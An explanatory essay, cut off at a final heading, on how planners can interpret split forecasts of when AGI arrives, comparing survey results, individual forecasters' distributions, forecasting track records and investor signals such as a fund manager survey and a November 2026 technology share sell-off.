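# Deciding under split forecasts of AI: fast transformation, slow progress or a market correction

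## What is being estimated, and what a split forecast means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, forecasters and investors disagree about when it will arrive. Some expect it within a year or two, others not before the middle of the century. Governments, companies and charities have to plan before anyone knows who is right. Some of the people they listen to expect AI either to transform the economy soon or to disappoint and lose investors a great deal of money, with little chance of anything in between.

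Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. Someone who says "my timeline is 2030" in conversation reduces the distribution to a single year and usually leaves out the threshold too, and both omissions cause problems.

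### The missing threshold

The forecast "AGI by 2030" is hard to judge right or wrong because people don't agree on what counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning state between requests.

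Part of the trouble is that people use "AGI" for two properties. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who require only generality can say that AGI came several years ago, while those who also require a creative spark, or the ability to learn from far less data, can say that it hasn't arrived yet.

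Forecasters mostly try to be more exact, but they do not all use the same threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. Under an undemanding one, AI need only match an ordinary worker in most occupations. "Top-expert-dominating AI" must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI, as the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky first defined it in 2016, means a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, much more than a doubling of technological progress.

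The RAND report also distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when businesses put it to work, and when it shows up in productivity, employment or security. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), so electricity's lag is a poor guide to how long AI's will be. But as long as there is a lag, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

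One person can give different dates for different capabilities. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role by 2032.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions, which readers tend to overlook. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, with the figure varying by author. A government deciding whether to slow development cannot treat that range as a prediction of what will happen.

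### Why a single year misleads

Even if everyone agrees on a threshold, a single year is a bad summary of a forecast. *Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a distribution then held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. It covers when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, has since moved to earlier dates, so the distribution's shape is now more useful than its numbers.

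Picture a curve drawn over the calendar. Its height at any date is the probability density, and the area under it between two dates is the probability that arrival falls between them. The whole area is 1. Call F(t) the area to the left of date t, which is the probability that AI has crossed the threshold by then. Three summaries follow:

- The mode is the date at which the curve is highest. Kokotajlo's was in 2028.
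- The median is the date at which F(t) = 0.5, so that arrival is as likely before it as after. Kokotajlo's was 2030.
- The 80% interval runs from the date at which F(t) = 0.1 to the date at which F(t) = 0.9. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

The curve is right-skewed, meaning that it climbs steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right. The early end of the interval is three years before the median, and the late end is more than twenty years after it. Arrival dates tend to have this shape because AI can only cross a new threshold in the future, and there is no limit to how late that can happen. With this shape, arrival by the most likely year can be improbable. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The average date is also a poor summary, because the long tail makes it later and anyone who puts some probability on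 "never" has no finite average.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, names the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror among the outlets that mistakenly compared the group's old mode with a newer figure based on medians. In a right-skewed distribution the mode comes before the median, so the comparison adds delay that no forecaster had reported. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

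Dividing the distribution by American presidential terms, as Ord does, shows how a single date can mislead planners. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord suspects that almost everyone who is told "four years" would take it to mean "between three and five".

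Some of the disagreement over timelines may come from the same source. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, with about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully warn that the world might be transformed within a few years and also say that ten or twenty years is more likely than just a few. Two people who each make only one of these statements will seem to disagree, even if they share the same forecast.

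### Three different splits

That disagreement is only apparent. A forecast can really be split in three ways, and people rarely say which they mean. Forecasters may fall into two camps, with their medians clustering around two dates. One person's distribution over dates may be bimodal, with two peaks and a less likely stretch between them. Or the distribution of the outcome that matters to the planner, such as economic growth or the return on an investment, may have two peaks, whatever the shape of the distribution over dates.

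None of these implies another. Suppose there are three panels of ten forecasters, and each forecaster estimates when AI will reach a stated threshold and how fast the economy will be growing in 2040.

| Panel | Median dates | Each member's distribution over dates | Each member's distribution over growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five near 2030, five near 2045 | One peak | One peak, near 3% |
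| B | All near 2034 | Two peaks, near 2029 and 2045 | One peak, near 3% |
| C | All near 2032 | One peak | Two peaks, near 3% and 15% |

The members of panel A disagree about how hard the remaining technical problems are, but they all expect businesses to adopt AI so slowly that growth in 2040 looks ordinary either way. Something like this technical disagreement exists among real forecasters. Ord reproduces the distributions that three well-known forecasters, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave in 2023 for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians are far apart, but the curves overlap a good deal and all have the same one-peaked shape, stretched by different amounts.

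The members of Panel B all believe that either present methods are enough, in which case the threshold falls around 2029, or researchers will need a new approach that takes until the 2040s. Their shared median falls between those dates, at a time none of them thinks likely. The members of Panel C agree about the date but are unsure what follows. They think AI may remove whatever limits growth, or a bottleneck such as energy or permits may remain, and that outcomes in between are unlikely.

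A planner's best response to a split forecast depends on which panel it comes from. Panel A's disagreement is a reason to ask each camp what evidence would change its view. With panel B, it is useful to watch for signs that current methods are reaching their limits. With panel C, more work on arrival dates would be almost useless.

Some forecasts that sound two-peaked have only one peak. Patel wrote that AGI comes "this decade or bust", then explained that the phrase meant a lower chance per year after 2030, once developers can no longer multiply their computing power as they have been doing. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is 10% for each of the next five years and 3% for each year after that. The overall probability of arrival is then 10% in year one, 6.6% in year five and 1.8% in year six, and it keeps falling, so there is no second peak.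 The first five years hold 41% of the probability, and the total does not reach half until year eleven. To predict a second peak, a forecaster needs a reason why later years should be more likely than the years just before them, as they are in panel B.

### AI progress and AI investment

"Transformation or correction" runs together two questions: how fast AI advances, and whether the people who paid for it get their money back. A correction here is a large fall in AI investment and asset prices. (Stock-market writers use the word for any 10% fall from a recent high, which is much milder.)

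The speed of AI progress doesn't determine whether investors in AI make money. AI could advance very fast while its investors lose money, because competition passes the gains to customers or because loans fall due before the revenue arrives. It could also advance slowly and earn steady profits that justify what investors paid. Ord sketches a scenario in which a bubble bursts and ruins the overextended first movers, and transformative AI then arrives in 2035 with different companies in the lead.

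The slogan "one or the other" is strictly true only if transformative AI and a market correction cannot both happen and their probabilities add up to 100%. Both conditions need an argument. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to transformative AI within five years and a 50% chance to a correction in the same period. The chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and even if it is 0, there is a 20% chance of neither.

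The questions are connected. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, treats signs of a bubble as evidence against imminent AGI too, since weak profits suggest products of little use. This argument has some force, because low demand can reflect limits in the technology, but investors can also overpay for a technology that works. The causes of a new "AI winter" that Sarma and colleagues consider plausible include a technical plateau, which would be a problem with AI itself, and tighter credit, a financial problem that would slow AI only afterwards. Heavy spending is ambiguous too, since a company may spend mainly for fear that a rival will succeed first. Some evidence about progress is more direct and doesn't depend on share prices. When Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in November 2026, the biggest single reason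 was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one number pays 35 times the stake. On average, the player loses 1/37 of the stake, or about 2.7%. Everyone at the table can know how the wheel works, what the odds are and what each result pays, so everyone who calculates the average loss will get the same answer. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called such situations risk and kept the word uncertainty for cases where nobody can do the calculation.

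RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that relates the main forces at work, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three apply to AI timing. People dispute whether larger versions of present systems will reach AGI, they give very different odds, and they disagree about how bad it would be to be caught unprepared compared with preparing too soon.

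The November update illustrates this. Less than three months earlier, the same team had published forecasts from its model of AI progress. Even with the most bullish team member's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold or more by November. METR's report then implied a speed-up of about that size. A roulette player wouldn't question the odds after seeing a 4% event, but Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts and started looking for what was wrong with the model. Outsiders should assume that any single set of AI odds, including the new ones, can fail in the same way.

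Probabilities are still useful when forecasts are split. Ord argues that when experts continue to disagree, each person should hold a broad distribution. RAND recommends looking for policies that hold up over a wide range of futures, instead of the best policy for one estimate, and adjusting them as information comes in. A planner can do both by using a broad distribution and then checking whether the plan still works if the distribution is wrong. Neither approach permits choosing the convenient date because experts consider it credible. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

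A planner first has to put the researchers' estimates on the same terms so they can be compared, and to assess investors' beliefs separately, because prices reflect much besides arrival dates. The planner can then combine the forecasts and test whether the dates, or the outcomes, really have two peaks. The next step is to write down a small set of sharply different futures, or branches, with a market correction possible in more than one of them, and to choose a plan that takes them all into account. Finally, the planner has to decide how much work to aim at early arrival and how much at late, decide how large a financial commitment to risk when one branch could end in insolvency, and fix in advance which observations should reopen the plan.

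## Comparing researchers' estimates on the same terms

A planner who collects AI forecasts should record each forecast's threshold, its date, who made it, the exact wording of the question, and as much of the distribution as the forecaster gave. One recent survey publishes all of this.

### An expert panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists the experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

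In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI will arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, even if people later get better at their jobs.

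The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To compare the panel with someone who gives one distribution over all dates, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

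- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is rough because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

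A footnote in the post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of skill and no limit on cost. The main text describes the question more fully, so it is the better guide to what the numbers mean.

The institute asked panelists to forecast a vote of the LEAP panel, giving the probability that more than half will agree that AGI exists and the year in which they will do so. That year may differ from the year AI crosses the threshold. A panelist might expect AI to cross it in 2045 and the majority to accept this in 2048, and the majority might also declare AGI too early. The institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so the vote is hypothetical for nearly all the dates in question.

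### How a share of votes became a probability

A question of this kind led to a reporting error in the panel's first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute then reported as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

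Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose "slow" answers 30% whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of victory.

Even asking experts directly about the panel's verdict would not reveal what they think of AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a blog post by titotal, shows this with an example. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it isn't, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid"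 is then 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), well above the expert's own 23% estimate for rapid progress.

Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025, and the institute had corrected its report by 2 December. According to the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Even with the correction, readers can't know what respondents meant. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute's researchers defended the format because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and a vote would let them score the forecasts anyway. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote.

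The institute did not repeat the error with the AGI question in wave 8. Panelists gave the probability of a majority, and the institute reported it as a probability.

### What a change of wording can do

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run a larger survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Their median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question about the full automation of labour had a median answer of 2116.

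Sarma and colleagues say part of the 69-year gap arises because full automation requires businesses to deploy the technology as well as developers to build it. Bouchard attributes almost all of the gap to the change in wording from "tasks" to "occupations". If Bouchard is right, many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the question's wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A planner who saw only the question about tasks would have put the chance by 2048 at about 50%.

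Superforecasters' estimates also change with the wording of the question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as profoundly. The second threshold is probably harder to meet, but the question also allowed twenty more years.

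These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. A newer wave, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

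### Individual forecasters and company leaders

Press reports of one person's forecast can conflict, so it is safer to take a forecaster's date directly from the forecaster. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, had published a January median of the end of 2030. Less than six weeks after Voss's article, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) appeared with the headline claim that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

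Kokotajlo's latest published view is in the November update by Lifland and colleagues. The update focuses on the arrival of the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought it would likely come during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

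They reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at judging which research is worth doing, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI performs gives late 2027, and extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate of current acceleration gives February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on data from one company. The METR estimate is also imprecise, as METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

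Company leaders usually give a range of years and a loose description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A year later, according to Sarma and colleagues, he expected AI to perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that a system with all human cognitive abilities might come in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that". That statement is more than a year old, so it can be compared only as a 2025 estimate. Some prominent forecasts give no description. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition, so nobody can grade the forecast, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

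In early 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a median date of about 2033 for AGI. Its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions because they must describe an event that can be checked. The table compares the main estimates.

| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every non-physical job, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065, if before 2100 |
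| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 | 80% interval from years to centuries away |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | – |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The site's own, easier criteria | Median about 2033 | – |
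| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mode 2028, median 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | Varies by author |
| Toby Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

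Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and the panel is real, rather than a result of different definitions or question dates. Kokotajlo's dates are much earlier even though his threshold, matching the world's top experts, takes more skill than the panel's, beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and a majority vote, but these seem unlikely to add more than a few years. The date of the question doesn't explain the gap either, since Kokotajlo's median was already 2030 before the panel answered.

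Dates can also be compared at the same probability. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, or by early 2031. The LEAP experts reach 20% in 2039, eight years later. The gap between the medians is nearly twenty years, with Ord's at 2038 and the panel's at about 2057. Ord and the panel disagree less about the chance of early arrival, which is what matters for many plans, than their medians suggest.

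### What the disagreement is about

Sarma and colleagues trace the real disagreement to three disputes, over capability, spread through the economy, and takeoff.

On capability, researchers disagree about whether present methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that language models cannot plan and have no internal model of how the world works. Some critics also doubt that present systems could invent the methods that would replace them. Developers may also run short of high-quality human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far AI-generated training data can fill the gap.

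Sarma and colleagues most want evidence on whether the largest new models improve on problems unlike those they were trained on. Some has since come from mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. Todd, who already expected fast progress, admits to having expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. The mathematical results count against the claim that present methods can't produce new ideas, at least in a field where others can check the result. They are weaker evidence about work such as running a company, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

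The second dispute is over how quickly capable AI would change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", expect regulation, liability and the work of reorganising firms to slow that change. Others reply that very capable AI could solve many of its own deployment problems. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster. A Danish study found minimal economic effects through early 2024. Both results are old for this field, and newer data of the same kind might not settle the argument. National statistics would show little effect if AI is going to matter less than people hope, but also if firms are still reorganising before a large gain.

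The takeoff dispute is about what happens once AI reaches human level. AI might automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, perhaps inside one company before outsiders notice. The speed-up might instead build gradually and give the world some warning. Or limits on hardware and data, or diminishing returns to research, might hold progress back for a decade or more. Sarma and colleagues wanted to know how much of AI research AI performs, but warned that developers might need more automation just to maintain the current pace. METR's November estimate partly addresses that concern because it is about the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

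Sarma and colleagues combine the answers into archetypes. Scaling maximalists think present methods are enough to reach AGI and expect it between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs new ideas. The more optimistic of them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the more sceptical in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology, but they expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

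These camps don't correspond to professions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

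Sarma and colleagues used the archetypes to sort arguments and did not count how many experts hold each view. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the report's text from the researchers' outlines. The researchers checked the drafts and removed errors, including invented citations. At least one inconsistency remains, in the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The summary defines it as machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later passage on the AI Impacts survey gives the much easier standard of doing most professions as well as a typical human. A planner who wants to use a number from the report should look up the original survey.

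### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In 2023 only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, although it paid respondents. It kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so correcting for this would make the survey's date somewhat earlier. The LEAP experts were invited, and 20 of the 76 from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Metaculus users choose to take part, and may be keener on technology than the public.

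Company leaders have money at stake. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI keep investment flowing because they are too vague and too distant for anyone to test. That argument fits forecasts that never define AGI well, but it fits Amodei's less well, because his claim about 2026 or 2027 can be tested soon and a public miss would hurt his credibility. Researchers outside the companies have their own aims. Lifland and colleagues, for example, argue for a pause in frontier development in the same post that announces their earlier dates. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a reason to check its evidence and to prefer forecasters who publish their methods.

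### The record so far

Nobody has a track record on AGI, because people have not agreed that it has arrived. Recent forecasts don't fit well with the common complaint that experts always place it 15 to 25 years away. The median Metaculus forecast put AGI about fifty years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. The complaint comes from a small set of historical predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected in 2012. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

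Forecasts of nearer events can already be checked. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly all had expected slower progress. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

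LEAP's experts made similar mistakes. In a survey in November and December 2025, they gave a median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd says the score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. The first is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is the mistake of projecting test scores by adding percentage points instead of multiplying. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

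Company leaders did fairly well in Todd's exercise. They were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four had failed. The failures included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The two records are compatible, because the ledger counts a missed deadline as a failure even if the event happens soon afterwards. The ledger also covers the most publicized predictions, and five is a very small sample.

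In a separate survey about 2025, the typical forecaster did better than LEAP's experts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, but too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. The participants' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants with long timelines did about as well as those with short ones, so an early date doesn't by itself show a better understanding of AI. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree about how much work remains after that.

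Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd expected the same, and finds that there has been no large effect so far.

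## Working out what investors believe

Unlike forecasters, investors rarely publish dates for transformative AI, so a planner has to infer their expectations from survey answers, share prices and the interest rates they accept on long-term loans. Their views deserve attention because they lose money when they are wrong. But these measures also depend on profits, politics and attitudes to risk, not only on when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

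### The November fund manager survey

Every month Bank of America asks fund managers how they have invested and what worries them. From 6 to 12 November 2026 it surveyed 169 managers who oversee $461 billion. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reported that a net 12% were overweight in technology shares, down from 37% in October.

A manager is overweight in technology when their fund holds a larger share of it than its benchmark index does. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight, so 40% overweight and 28% underweight would give a net 12%. Even after the net figure fell from 37% to 12%, more managers were overweight than underweight. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) points out that managers did not cut technology from 37% to 12% of their assets.

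Several other questions concerned hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. The managers also named the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. According to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026), 34% chose an AI bubble and 31% chose a credit event at a hyperscaler, such as a default. None of these questions asked about AGI, and people with opposite timelines could give the same answers:

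| Answer | Managers | Why someone who expects AGI by 2030 might give it | Why someone who expects AGI after 2050 might give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are overinvesting | Net 38%, a record | Competition will pass the gains to customers | The products will not earn enough |
| A hyperscaler will announce a spending cut within six months | 52% | Local opposition will hold up building | Demand will disappoint |
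| An AI bubble is the top tail risk | 34% | Prices have run ahead of profits, though the technology works | The technology will stall |
| A recession is coming | 3% | AI will lift growth | The economy does not depend much on AI |

As with the LEAP panel's votes, the 52% is a share of managers, not a probability.

The managers had turned against spending on AI more than against shares in general. Only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the lowest figure since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Yet they held 3.6% of their assets in cash, down from 3.9%, and other investors put a net $2.6 billion into technology funds in the week to 11 November. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era* (Stringham, 2026) interprets the answers as a sign that investors have begun to separate spending from results. The survey questions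 support that reading better than they support any conclusion about AI timelines.

The survey's timing also matters. The survey opened the day after a sharp fall in technology shares, and investors became gloomier about AI spending in the same week that Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines.

### The sell-off of 5 November

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters approved ballot measures to limit data centre construction. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the index closed nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. A fall of that size is a correction in the milder, stock-market sense.

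Analysts blamed the selloff on the prospect of fewer data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity that American companies were expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Higher interest rates had already made borrowing harder for "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power.

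The pattern of losses supports that explanation. An index of chip makers fell 12%, with Nvidia down 9% and AMD down 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2.2%. Chip makers depend on customers building new data centres. Amazon and Alphabet already own many, and a shortage could even let them charge more. If investors had decided that AI was useless, the owners of existing data centres would probably have lost more.

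Chip shares kept falling at first, and by 16 November their index was 27% below its early October level. Technology shares then recovered a little. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) puts the Nasdaq at 24,479 at the end of the month, close to its level just after the sell-off. Alphabet rose 7.35% that day after an investment bank ranked the company's new Gemini model among the best. By 2 December the Nasdaq had reached 24,689, still roughly a tenth below its October record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). It fell 2.3% on 4 December after a weak jobs report, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

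Reporters attributed most of these moves to elections, building permits, interest rates and employment figures. Some of these factors bear on timelines indirectly, since fewer data centres could slow AI progress. But a planner who used the October high and the November low to estimate the probability of AGI would mostly be measuring other things.

### Why a share price does not reveal a probability

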